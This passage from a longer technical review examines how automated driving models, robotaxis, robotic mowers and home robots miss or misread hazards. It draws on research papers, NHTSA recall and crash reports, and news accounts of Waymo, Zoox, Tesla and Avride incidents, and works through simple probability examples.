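Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give different impressions of how much a driving model relies on the image. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the camera image from Impromptu-VLA, a model with 3 billion parameters. In the open-loop test, its average error rose only from 31 to 33 centimetres. The model still had a text record of the car's last three seconds, which is often enough to predict the next three. In the closed-loop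 test, which used dangerous situations, its safety score fell by 14.6%.

Even that fall is hard to interpret, because the model had collisions in 76.6% of the scenarios with the image and 79.3% without it. The model did make some use of the image. In one scenario, it slowed for a stationary car when it had the image and drove on when it didn't. Severely reducing the image's resolution lowered the safety score by 31.5%, more than removing the image did.

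In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly which scenes contained the obstacle from the model's internal visual signals, so the information about the obstacle had reached the model. Even so, 58.1% of the paths the model planned ran into the space the obstacle occupied.

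The planned speed depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. In recordings of unusual events such as roadworks, removing the record of the car's motion changed the planned forward movement about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras. The model's written reasoning also had little effect on the plan. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the distance the model planned to travel changed by only 41 centimetres.

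Cercola and colleagues ran a closed-loop test on 24 scenes in which the car ahead stopped and the model had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the stopped car in 13 of them. It had no collisions when the car ahead kept moving. When the researchers gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position and made it penalise paths that went too far forward, the collisions fell to zero, so the model could produce a safe stop.

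This resembles the habit of answering "going ahead", with the expectation coming from the car's current speed. But the model's internal signals did contain the obstacle, so better recognition alone might not have prevented the collisions. The record of past speed may not be the only cause, because VaVAM, a driving model that receives no direct speed input, collided as often in the same scenes.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a report on an entry to a closed-loop driving contest, describes a similar weakness. In early runs, most of the collisions that were the model's fault involved slower or stationary vehicles ahead that it hadn't planned to brake for. The entrants added an object detector that could trigger emergency braking independently of the model's plan.

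Cercola and colleagues simulated all their hazards and made the scenes deliberately difficult, so their 13 collisions in 24 scenes don't estimate how often a car would crash. In ordinary recordings, only 2.5% of Alpamayo's planned paths overlapped a stationary object, and most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb that didn't require braking. Recordings rarely include a car approaching a stopped obstacle at speed, because human drivers usually brake early. A model can therefore do well on thousands of hours of recorded driving that barely test whether it would stop.

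## Road hazards that only the scene as a whole reveals

A detector can draw a box around a car stopped in the lane, but some road hazards are arrangements of objects rather than single objects. A line of cones closes a lane, smoke across a street may hide a fire crew, and a police car weaving across lanes is holding back the traffic behind it. An officer's raised hand overrules a green light. In each case, most of the scene looks like an ordinary road where the car can keep going, and only a few cues suggest otherwise.

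### How a few cues close a road

Each traffic cone is easy to detect and steer around, but a line of cones closes a whole lane, even with large gaps between them. The US manual on road signs advises that the gaps, in feet, be no larger than the speed limit in miles per hour where the lane tapers off, and no more than twice that along the closed lane. With a limit of 55 mph, this allows gaps of up to about 17 and 34 metres. A taxi less than 5 metres long can drive through without touching a cone, and software that only avoids occupied space would treat the gap as free.

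One cue is rarely enough to establish that a lane is closed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a freeway lane is open 2,000 times for every time it is closed. A cone near the lane line favours "closed" by 20 to 1, since cones also turn up on verges and in the backs of lorries. A flashing amber light favours it by 20 to 1 as well, and a stream of cars merging out of the lane by 10 to 1. Taken alone, each cue still leaves the odds at 100 to 1 or more against a closure. If the cues are independent, all three together give

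20 × 20 × 10 × 1/2,000 = 2,

or 2 to 1 in favour of a closure. Software that considered each cue separately, and ignored any possibility below 25%, would miss the closure even though it had detected every cone. (Ten cones aren't ten independent cues, because a lorry that sheds its load can leave ten cones too. The line they form is better evidence than their number.)

Testers can't check for contextual misrecognition here by moving the hazard to another scene, because the hazard is part of the scene. They can instead keep the same cones, signs and lights and change the road around them, for example from a freeway to a city street. If the software recognises the closure on the street but not on the freeway, the freeway setting caused the miss. None of the published accounts of the cases below describes such a test, so they can't establish that context was the cause.

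### Six recalls in a year

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo and Zoox filed six recalls with NHTSA over scenes of this kind. For these companies, which own their taxis, a recall means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive.

| Filed | Company and vehicles | Scene | What went wrong, on the published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Waymo, 3,067 | Stopped school bus | Yielded to the bus, then drove on to get out of its way |
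| May 2026 | Waymo, 3,791 | Flooded road | Detected the water but only slowed down |
| June 2026 | Waymo, 3,871 | Freeway roadworks | Failed to recognise the roadworks, gave other hazards priority, or both |
| July 2026 | Zoox, 105 | Smoke over a fire | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Waymo, 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | Probably failed to recognise some closures |
| November 2026 | Waymo, 4,488 | Officer directing traffic | Obeyed a stop signal, then moved when the officer was out of sight |

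The November count comes from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Each figure is the number of vehicles with the affected software, and far fewer made the errors. Most of Waymo's cars appear in several rows.

The published accounts describe these failures only at the level of the whole driving system and don't attribute any of them to a VLM or another multimodal model. Waymo uses its Driving VLM for rare and complicated scenes, so that model ought to help with roadworks and emergencies. In these cases, it may have given a wrong answer, given the right answer too late, or played no part.

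### Closed freeway lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 cases in which its taxis drove into freeway roadworks. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when taxis drove past ramp-closure signs that Waymo says they did not recognise.

The other seven all happened on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where taxis drove between cones and into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause is a planning error. For instance, if traffic ahead brakes sharply, the software might treat an empty coned-off lane as an escape route. Waymo doesn't specify the other hazards, or how many of the seven cases each cause explains.

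Elliot Slade, a passenger quoted in CBS News's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, said his taxi sped up one day in May despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. He also described lanes merging and cars "all over the place". His account doesn't settle the cause either. The taxi may have sped up because its software hadn't recognised the roadworks and the lane was clear, or because it was avoiding the merging cars.

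Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The company told NHTSA that the new software is better at recognising freeway construction zones and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. The software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, so it doesn't need to be certain before it acts. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance, which should help with closures like those in Phoenix but not with those set up without notice. It began returning its taxis to freeways on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

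Taxis entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the November recalls in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, counts eight cases between 1 October and 6 November and attributes them to taxis failing to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a coned-off area on 9 November, and Waymo then added more restrictions. The company reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 cases.

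On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV found they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited three taxis that drove into roadworks on Route 101 on 5 November and one that tried to pass police vehicles on another freeway the next day. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city on the day of the ban but continued testing with a specialist at the wheel. It was the company's second suspension of freeway rides since launching them in 2025, according to *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

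The DMV also said that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action, as CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The June remedy therefore didn't cover every closure, though it may have made such errors rarer. The published counts were 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, we can't tell whether the rate fell.

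On 20 November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The DMV will lift its ban only after Waymo shows that its corrections work, including around emergency vehicles.

### Police officers and fire scenes

The police vehicles that the taxi tried to pass on 6 November were running a *traffic break*. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can overtake while a crew clears debris or a crash ahead. He had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police the first time he encountered it. The Waymo taxi kept trying to get past. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*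 (Potter, 2026) reports that footage shows an officer swerving in front of the taxi to slow it down.

Every object in a traffic break is familiar, but the officer signals drivers to stay back through the patrol car's movement over several seconds. A single frame could therefore show the car and its lights clearly and still not contain enough information. The published accounts don't establish whether the software failed to recognise the manoeuvre or recognised it and planned to overtake anyway. Either error is plausible because overtaking a slow vehicle is acceptable in most freeway traffic.

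The recall over hand signals is clearer. In May 2026 a Waymo taxi correctly stopped at an intersection when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the taxi drove off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Tiền Phong reports Waymo's explanation that the software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. Waymo said this was the only collision it had linked to the fault, and it finished updating its cars on 6 November.

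The taxi had recognised the signal but failed to retain it. Uber's software failed similarly in the Tempe crash, discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. An officer's stop signal applies until the officer ends it, so a driving system has to store it as it stores a speed limit after passing the sign.

Zoox's recall is harder to classify. On 20 June an unoccupied taxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. An employee remotely guided it backwards, and emergency workers then blocked two of the three lanes with cones. Zoox gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), and The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events.

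Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which leaves unclear whether the software failed to recognize the smoke or recognized it and responded wrongly. The hard braking suggests that the software eventually detected something, but not whether that was the smoke or something inside it. Smoke can look much like harmless steam, so the software has to judge a grey cloud partly by its surroundings, such as a fire engine or people standing back. Occlusion was part of the problem in Las Vegas, because the smoke hid some of these cues and there were no cones to make up for them. On 15 July, Zoox released an update that it says improves the software's existing ability to detect smoke.

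A week earlier, NHTSA (2026) had sent developers a letter about driverless cars at emergency scenes. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, described several cases of cars driving into such scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or cones. He called this inability a *functional insufficiency*, a safety engineering term for a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even though no part has broken. A circumstance that turns this limit into dangerous behaviour is a *triggering condition*, for example smoke over a fire scene without cones.

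The term makes it harder for a developer to argue that a car was safe because all its sensors and computers were working. Morrison also rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". But he didn't name any company or say how many incidents occurred. He also treated failures to recognise a scene and failures to respond to it as one problem, so the letter is better evidence that regulators consider the problem serious than of its causes.

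### Floods and school buses

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and carried on. Waymo gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It is the clearest case here of a vehicle recognising a hazard but responding badly.

Slowing down is often a sensible response to an uncertain hazard, but it helps less with a flood. A closer look at muddy water may not reveal how deep it is, and a slow car can still lose control in deep water. The right response therefore depends on both the type of hazard and how likely it is.

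Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where the flood risk was high. This avoids the decision about whether to enter a flooded road instead of improving it, and it depends on predicting where water will collect. According to CBS News, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because taxis were entering flooded streets. The pause suggests that the first restrictions weren't enough.

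The school bus recall shows that software can recognise a scene and then misinterpret it. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its taxis yielded to such buses but then drove on too early. The software had a separate feature to keep the taxi from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While the taxi was yielding, the software sometimes determined that the taxi was in the way and moved it.

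This feature caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how Waymo predicted what other road users would do. The first known case came on 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It changed the software in November so that avoiding a blockage no longer took priority over waiting for the bus.

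That update may have fixed only one of several causes. NHTSA had opened an investigation after a media report about a taxi that approached a stopped school bus from a side street and passed in front of it. In November 2026 the agency began a new inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether Waymo's update had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. If some of those taxis never recognised that they had to stop, changing their priorities wouldn't have prevented the violations.

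### Signals and hazards that aren't there

The school bus software responded to a conflict that didn't exist. The best-known visual errors of this kind come from Tesla's driver assistance. In July 2021, Tesla owner Jordan Nelson posted a video of his car's display repeatedly showing a yellow traffic light where a low, yellow moon was over the road. He said the car kept trying to slow down.

The moon is about half a degree across, the same apparent size as a 30 cm traffic light lens about 33 metres away. In a single image the two can therefore match in size, colour and shape, and the moon's position above the road makes a traffic light more plausible. A tester could check whether the position matters by putting the same yellow disc over a picture of the sea. Movement is a more reliable way to tell the two apart. As the car drives the next 16 or 17 metres, which takes 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h,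 a real lens doubles in apparent size while the moon stays the same.

A video from June 2021 shows a different error. A Tesla was following a lorry loaded with unlit traffic lights, and the car's display showed one traffic light after another flying towards it. The detector correctly identified the objects as traffic lights, but the software failed to take into account that lights on the back of a lorry don't control traffic. This isn't contextual misrecognition, because the scene context supported the right answer.

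Needless braking is more dangerous than a wrong picture on a display, and its cause is often harder to establish. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. The agency knew of no crashes or injuries then. A driver can report that the road looked empty, but not what the software had detected. The cause may also be unrelated to the scene. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a communication fault between two onboard chips could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking.

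Trying to catch more real closures can also increase needless braking. Suppose a taxi meets one unmapped lane closure in every 10,000 km of freeway driving, and its software wrongly suspects a closure once every 1,000 km. Even if it catches every real closure, 10 out of 11 alarms will be false. False alarms do little harm if the car only slows gently, as Waymo's June update appears to make it do, but much more if it makes an emergency stop.

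## Animals on the road, in the garden and in the home

A car that brakes for every suspected lane closure or every animal will often brake unnecessarily. A pigeon in the lane nearly always flies off in time, so a car that stopped for every bird would constantly hold up traffic. But a nesting duck may stay where it is, so the car has to tell the two apart from a distance, using a small patch of pixels.

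### Why animals are hard to recognise

Animals vary more in shape and size than pedestrians do. They range from hedgehogs to moose, and even a single cat has a different outline when it sits, stalks or sleeps. A model probably needs more training examples of animals than of people, but it usually gets far fewer. nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, has about 1.2 million labelled boxes, of which 787 contain animals, and its standard detection test leaves animals out. COCO has labels for ten kinds of animal, including elephants, zebras and giraffes but not deer or kangaroos.

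Waymo's private collection is much larger, but outsiders can't check how well it covers animals. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, asked in Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, whether Waymo had trained its software adequately on cats, dogs and small children, by day and night. In the same article, the Berkeley engineer Scott Moura said that the software has to predict how an animal will react to the car as well as detect it.

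Animals are also closely tied to places and seasons, so a context prior learned in one place can be badly wrong in another. State Farm (2025), a US insurer, estimated that drivers had a 1 in 139 chance of an animal collision in the year to June 2025, but 1 in 40 in West Virginia. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *HLDI Study Wild Animal Collisions* found that claims peak in November, when deer mate, and are rarest in August. Suppose deer are 3.5 times as common in West Virginia as where a model learned its prior. The dark shape to which the model gives a 2% chance of being a deer would then have a chance of about 7%. (Collision rates are only a rough guide to how often a camera records a deer.)

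### Four ways to fail

A car can respond wrongly to an animal for four reasons, which its logs would usually distinguish:

| Failure | What the log would contain | Could the scene be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | No object at the animal's position | Yes, if the animal was in clear view |
| Taken for another thing | An object with the wrong label, such as "bag" | Yes |
| Judged too small to matter | An object that the planner treated as safe to drive over | Only indirectly, through a wrong label |
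| Wrongly predicted | The right label, with a path the animal didn't take | Yes, but this is a prediction error, not misrecognition |

The rule about size is partly a design choice. Cars often drive over flat cardboard and small branches, so developers need to set a size below which the car doesn't brake. A duck lying down is perhaps 20 cm high. With the illustrative lidar limits used earlier (0.4 cm for each metre of distance, plus 2 cm), the car can detect the duck from 45 metres away, which leaves plenty of room to stop at city speeds. If the car still runs over it, the size rule may be at fault.

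A car can also get all four steps right and hit the animal anyway, because the animal appeared too close to avoid.

### What the crash reports establish

Companies that run automated cars in the US must report a crash to NHTSA if it meets conditions in the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* (SGO), which include a person's death, a trip to hospital, a tow or a certain amount of property damage. A crash that kills a small wild animal could therefore go unreported. NHTSA doesn't collect the distance each company drives, so the reports can't give a collision rate. Companies also write the reports themselves and may have to file them before verifying the details.

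Animals make up a small part of the crash record. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an NHTSA analysis, covers 1,437 crashes of light vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. In 21 of them (1.5%), the vehicle ran forward into a pedestrian or an animal. The analysis doesn't separate the two.

The individual reports, republished by the tracking website Platform Aeronaut, are more informative. In several, a parked vehicle hid the animal. *Report 30270-11698* (2025) describes a domestic animal that came out from in front of a parked vehicle on a narrow street in Austin, into the path of a Waymo taxi travelling at 16 mph. In another *NHTSA SGO crash report* from Austin that month, an animal that "appears to be a cat" came out from behind a parked vehicle. *Report 30270-10957* (2025) describes a taxi in Phoenix that had just passed two parked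 vehicles when an animal entered the road in front of the second one.

In Burlingame, California, a deer ran into the lane of a taxi recorded at 48 mph, and the taxi had to be towed, according to *Report 30270-15249* (2026). The report doesn't mention the taxi slowing down. With the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, a car at 48 mph needs about 39 metres to stop, but the report doesn't give how far away the deer was when it appeared.

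Waymo says the taxi slowed in three cases. One involved a raccoon in Del Valle, Texas, where *Report 30270-13663* gives the speed as 49 mph. Another involved a domestic animal in Los Angeles (*Report 30270-15002*, 2026). In the third, a dog walked out between two parked cars in San Francisco (*Report 30270-15403*, 2026). The taxi slowed and steered left, but the dog kept crossing and hit the taxi's front right side.

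Slowing for an animal is good evidence that the software detected something, but not that it recognised an animal. None of these accounts gives the label the software assigned or the delay between the animal's appearance and its detection, so they neither establish a context error nor rule one out. A model might, for example, have taken half a second longer to recognise a raccoon on a main road than it would have in a wood. Counts of animal collisions also need careful interpretation, since an *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) lists a Tesla robotaxi's crash with an animal while the car was stopped.

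### Three animals in San Francisco

On 21 May 2023 a Waymo car with a safety driver killed a small dog in San Francisco. The dog had run out from behind a parked vehicle while the car was travelling at about 23 mph. Waymo said the system correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*). The safety driver said they could not see the dog as it ran out.

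Waymo simulated the collision with a model of an always-attentive driver and concluded that this driver would also have hit the dog. Under the earlier braking assumptions, a car travelling at 23 mph needs nearly 11 metres to stop, so the conclusion is plausible if the dog appeared closer than that. But Waymo supplied both the label and the simulation. It also hasn't published when the car identified the dog, and an identification half a second late would still count as correct.

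The death of KitKat, a shop cat, is better documented. On the night of 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped on 16th Street to pick up passengers. Waymo first said that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". A December article in Mission Local (2025) describes surveillance video showing the cat under the car for about 25 seconds. A woman crouches by the front right tyre to coax him out, then steps back, and the taxi leaves within seconds.

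Waymo's report to NHTSA is closer to the video than to the company's first statement. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), the cat sat partly under the front right corner of the taxi, a pedestrian appeared to reach for it, and the cat moved further underneath. The taxi then drove off, and its rear right tyre hit the cat. Waymo filed the report in November, before the shop's footage was public, so the details probably came from the taxi's recordings. If so, the sensors recorded the cat, but the software may not have recognised it at the time.

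Experts told Mission Local that driverless cars have no sensors underneath because dirt would soon cover them. Cummings's claim that such cars "don't have a memory" and forget a hidden animal at once is too general. Tracking software carries objects from frame to frame, but it may drop an object it can no longer detect. Waymo's taxi made a similar error when it stopped following a police officer's signal once the officer was out of view. Moura also compared the case with a 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman trapped beneath it.

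This doesn't look like contextual misrecognition, because a cat under the car would be just as hard to detect outside a farmhouse. The context could even have helped, since people rarely crouch beside a wheel without a reason, but the taxi apparently didn't use that clue.

A month later, another Waymo taxi hit a small, unleashed dog at Scott and Eddy streets at about 8 pm, Mission Local reported. The dog was reportedly hurt so badly that it had to be put down, according to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*. A filing that matches the time and city, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13270* (2025), records only that the taxi was travelling at 20 mph and made contact with a domestic animal in its lane. It doesn't mention braking or describe the animal running or coming out from behind anything. Any of the four failures could explain the collision, or the dog may have appeared too late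 to avoid.

### The duck in Austin

The best candidate for a recognition error is a collision on 31 March 2026, when a test car from the company Avride killed a duck near a lake in Austin. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14654* (2026) describes clear weather at 8:07 am, a car travelling at 15 mph and a duck "lying down in the road". The car went straight ahead and hit it. At that speed a car needs only about 5 metres to stop, and nothing in the report suggests that the duck was hidden or moved suddenly.

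The car may not have detected the duck, or may have mistaken it for litter. It may also have treated the duck as too small to brake for, or predicted that it would fly away, as most birds do. The first two explanations could involve context. Avride could test this by putting the same duck, in the same pose, on a grassy lakeside path and checking whether the software recognises it there.

Axios' *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller* (2026) quotes a witness who said the car didn't slow down or stop after the collision. Avride confirmed that a safety driver was at the wheel, but the driver didn't prevent the collision either. The duck may have been harder to notice than the report suggests, or the driver may not have been watching closely. Avride paused testing around the lake and later excluded nearby streets from its operating area, according to the AI Incident Database's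 *Incident 1678*. Avoiding the area protects the ducks there but doesn't explain the error.

### When the car does brake

People can be hurt when a self-driving car yields to an animal. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13372* (2025) describes a crash in Phoenix in December 2025. A dog stepped off the kerb, and a Waymo taxi began to slow and move into the next lane. A car behind ran into the taxi, and the taxi's passenger was taken to hospital with minor injuries. The report doesn't mention any contact with the dog.

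The taxi responded to a real animal, not a false alarm, and the driver behind is normally expected to leave enough room for the car ahead to slow. But the case shows why a planner has to account for following traffic before it brakes for an animal. Rear-end crashes are common for automated cars. Wiacek counted 446, and in 97% of them another vehicle hit the automated one. Most don't resemble the Phoenix crash, though. When the struck car had no safety driver, it was already stopped 78% of the time and slowing only 9% of the time.

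### How often people hit animals

Human drivers often hit animals. State Farm estimated 1.7 million US insurance claims for animal collisions in the year to June 2025, of which more than 1.1 million involved deer. State Farm's *How likely are you to have an animal collision?* puts the following year's total at over 1.6 million.

The AAA Foundation's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) cites an estimate of 350,000 police-reported crashes with deer and other large animals in 2017, with 42,000 injuries and 300 deaths. Michigan Traffic Crash Facts recorded 58,324 deer crashes in the state in 2024. They injured 1,816 people and killed 14, seven of them motorcycle riders.

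Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 1.7 million claims are about one per 1.9 million miles. At that rate, 200 million miles of driving would produce about 100 claims. Comparing this figure with Waymo's reports would not show which driving is safer, because Waymo drives mostly in cities, where deer are scarce, and its reports include cats and small dogs, which a human driver may hit without damaging the car or making a claim. A fair comparison would need human and automated mileage on the same streets and the same rule for counting animals.

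### Kangaroos and the shortage of pictures

In the best-known case of an unfamiliar animal confusing a car, the car misjudged the animal's distance. In 2017 David Pickett, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, told the broadcaster ABC that kangaroos confused the company's large-animal detection system, which Volvo had developed with moose in Sweden. The system used the ground as a reference for distance, so a kangaroo in mid-hop seemed further away than it was.

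The geometry is simple. A camera at height h can estimate the distance to an animal from how far below the horizon its feet appear, as long as the feet are on the ground. If the animal is at distance d and its feet are at height z, the estimate becomes

d × h / (h − z).

If the camera is 1.4 metres up and a kangaroo 40 metres away has its feet half a metre off the ground, the software estimates the distance as about 62 metres. When the kangaroo lands, the estimate drops by 22 metres. The car could make this mistake even if it recognised the kangaroo perfectly. Volvo was still developing its self-driving cars at the time. A lidar would avoid this particular error because it measures distance directly.

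In 2018 Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi, at Deakin University in Australia, generated 17,000 artificial depth images of traffic scenes with kangaroos, because few labelled real ones existed. A detector they trained on some of these images reached an average precision (a summary of precision and recall over all confidence thresholds) of 92% on others. The detector also found kangaroos in real recordings without further training, but the 92% applies only to artificial images.

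In 2020, Beery and colleagues added computer-generated deer to camera-trap pictures in which real deer were rare, and the classifier made fewer errors on real deer. Varied artificial scenes helped more than repetitive ones. This is encouraging for recognising rare animals, although a self-driving car must also do so while moving and in time to brake.

Body heat is a cue that depends less on the scene. Since about 2013, carmakers including BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Audi have sold night-vision systems that detect heat and warn drivers about large animals. A warm deer stands out against a cold verge whether or not deer are common there. The contrast is weaker on a hot evening, and the systems are less useful for cats because they focus on large animals.

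### Hedgehogs and robotic mowers

The best experimental evidence about small animals comes from tests of robotic mowers. In 2021 the Danish biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 mower models on dead hedgehogs. They used hedgehogs in four weight classes, placed each in three positions, and graded the damage on a six-category scale.

Every mower had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected young hedgehogs weighing less than 200 grams. Some mowers caused severe injuries, while others consistently caused none. Pivoting blades, skid plates under the blades, and front-wheel drive made a mower safer. The harm therefore depended largely on what happened after contact, much as a car's braking affects the harm from a late detection.

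These mowers didn't try to recognise anything at a distance, so the garden setting didn't mislead them. The tests used dead hedgehogs, which can't show how live ones would behave. Rasmussen and colleagues later observed 50 live hedgehogs as a mower without blades approached them, and used the results to design a standard safety test with hedgehog-shaped dummies.

The number of hedgehogs that robotic mowers injure is uncertain. The biologist Anne Berger collected 370 cases of hedgehogs with cuts in Germany between June 2022 and September 2023, and at least 47% of the animals died. Mowers could have caused many of the wounds, but strimmers and other tools also cut hedgehogs, and people often found the animals long after the injury. Hedgehogs are active mainly at night, so mowing only by day removes much of the risk without the mower having to recognize them.

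Manufacturers now sell mowers with cameras and advertise them as able to avoid animals. The 2021 contact tests are weak evidence of how these machines perform. A mower with a camera can detect a hedgehog before touching it, but it can also mistake a curled-up hedgehog for a pile of leaves. A good test would place hedgehogs of several sizes on open lawn, in long grass and among leaves, by day and at night, and compare results across these settings for hedgehogs that are equally visible.

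Test results also depend on the test object. A mower with a heat sensor could fail to stop for a cold dummy but still stop for a live hedgehog. A mower whose camera model was trained on pictures of dummies could stop for the dummy but not the hedgehog. Warm, realistic dummies would help with the first problem, and testing on shapes that the maker hasn't used in training would help with the second.

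### Live pets and soft toys

There is much less evidence about home robots and pets. The context studies suggest what could go wrong, but none tested a robot near a live animal. No public record comparable to NHTSA's covers pet injuries caused by home robots.

It is hard to tell a live cat from a toy or a cushion in a single picture, because the toy may have the same shape, colour and fur. A robot can also watch for breathing. A sleeping cat takes roughly 20 to 30 breaths a minute, or one every two or three seconds, so a two-second pause may miss a full breath, while six seconds should cover two or three. The cat's side may move only a few millimetres, so the robot has to hold its camera still, and a blanket can hide the movement completely.

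Warmth can help identify an animal, but it can also mislead. A cushion stays warm after a cat leaves it, and thick fur or a towel can hide a cat's heat. If the signs conflict, the robot can leave the object alone and ask someone, since leaving a toy on the sofa does far less harm than putting a cat in the washing machine.

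## Household hazards that depend on where an object is

Leaving a doubtful object alone isn't always safe in a home. A towel on a lit hob can start a fire, and a tidying robot may have put it there. Two kinds of error can lead to such accidents. The robot may misname an object because of the room it is in, for example by mistaking bleach in a drinks bottle on the kitchen table for a drink. It may also name every object correctly but overlook a *relational hazard*, a danger that comes from how things are arranged, such as a towel on a hob or a knife within a child's reach.

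### Clearing a table

Suppose a family tells its robot to clear the table after a meal. The table holds plates, a sharp knife, a tea towel and a lemonade bottle that now contains bleach. The hob is still on, and a three-year-old is playing in the next room.

Suppose a home robot sees a bottle of cleaning fluid on a table laid with glasses. In this invented example, the bottle's shape favours "drink" over "cleaning fluid" by 5 to 1 and the table favours "drink" by 1,000 to 1, so the combined odds are 5,000 to 1 for "drink". In a cupboard of cleaning products that favours "cleaning fluid" by 50 to 1, the same bottle would give odds of 10 to 1 for "cleaning fluid". The bottle is misleading too, but this is contextual misrecognition because the answer changes with the place. Having mistaken the bottle on the table for a drink, the robot puts it in the fridge beside the juice, and someone may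 drink from it hours later.

The robot could avoid this by asking. The chance that the bottle contains cleaning fluid is 1 in 5,001, or about 0.02%. If putting bleach in the fridge is 10,000 times as bad as bothering the family with a question, the robot should ask whenever the chance is above 1 in 10,001. So it should ask about this bottle, provided its software hasn't discarded such a small probability.

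The robot names the knife and the towel correctly. It moves the knife to a low shelf in the living room and lays the towel on the hob, which is flat and empty like the worktop beside it. A log of its labels would contain no errors. To recognise the fire risk, the software has to establish that the object is a towel, that the surface is a hob, that the towel is on the hob and that the hob is hot. If it gets each of these right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all four right

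0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

of the time. It then has to apply the knowledge that cloth burns. The danger from the knife depends on who lives in the home, and a picture of the shelf may not include the child.

A model can overlook a relational hazard, such as a towel near a lit hob, for reasons other than contextual misrecognition. But the room could cause the error if, for instance, the model has learned from kitchen photographs that towels near cookers are normal. A tester could check this by changing the room while keeping the towel and the lit hob the same.

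### Searching a room for hazards

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VLMs can find relational hazards already in a room. Each model controlled an inspector in a simulated home, received only the inspector's camera view, and had 20 steps to walk, turn, look up or down, and report hazards. The 1,000 tasks contain 3,000 hazards of five kinds. Examples include a pillow on a stove, a microwave in a sink and a knife on a coffee table. A report counted as correct only if it gave both the right kind of hazard and the right object.

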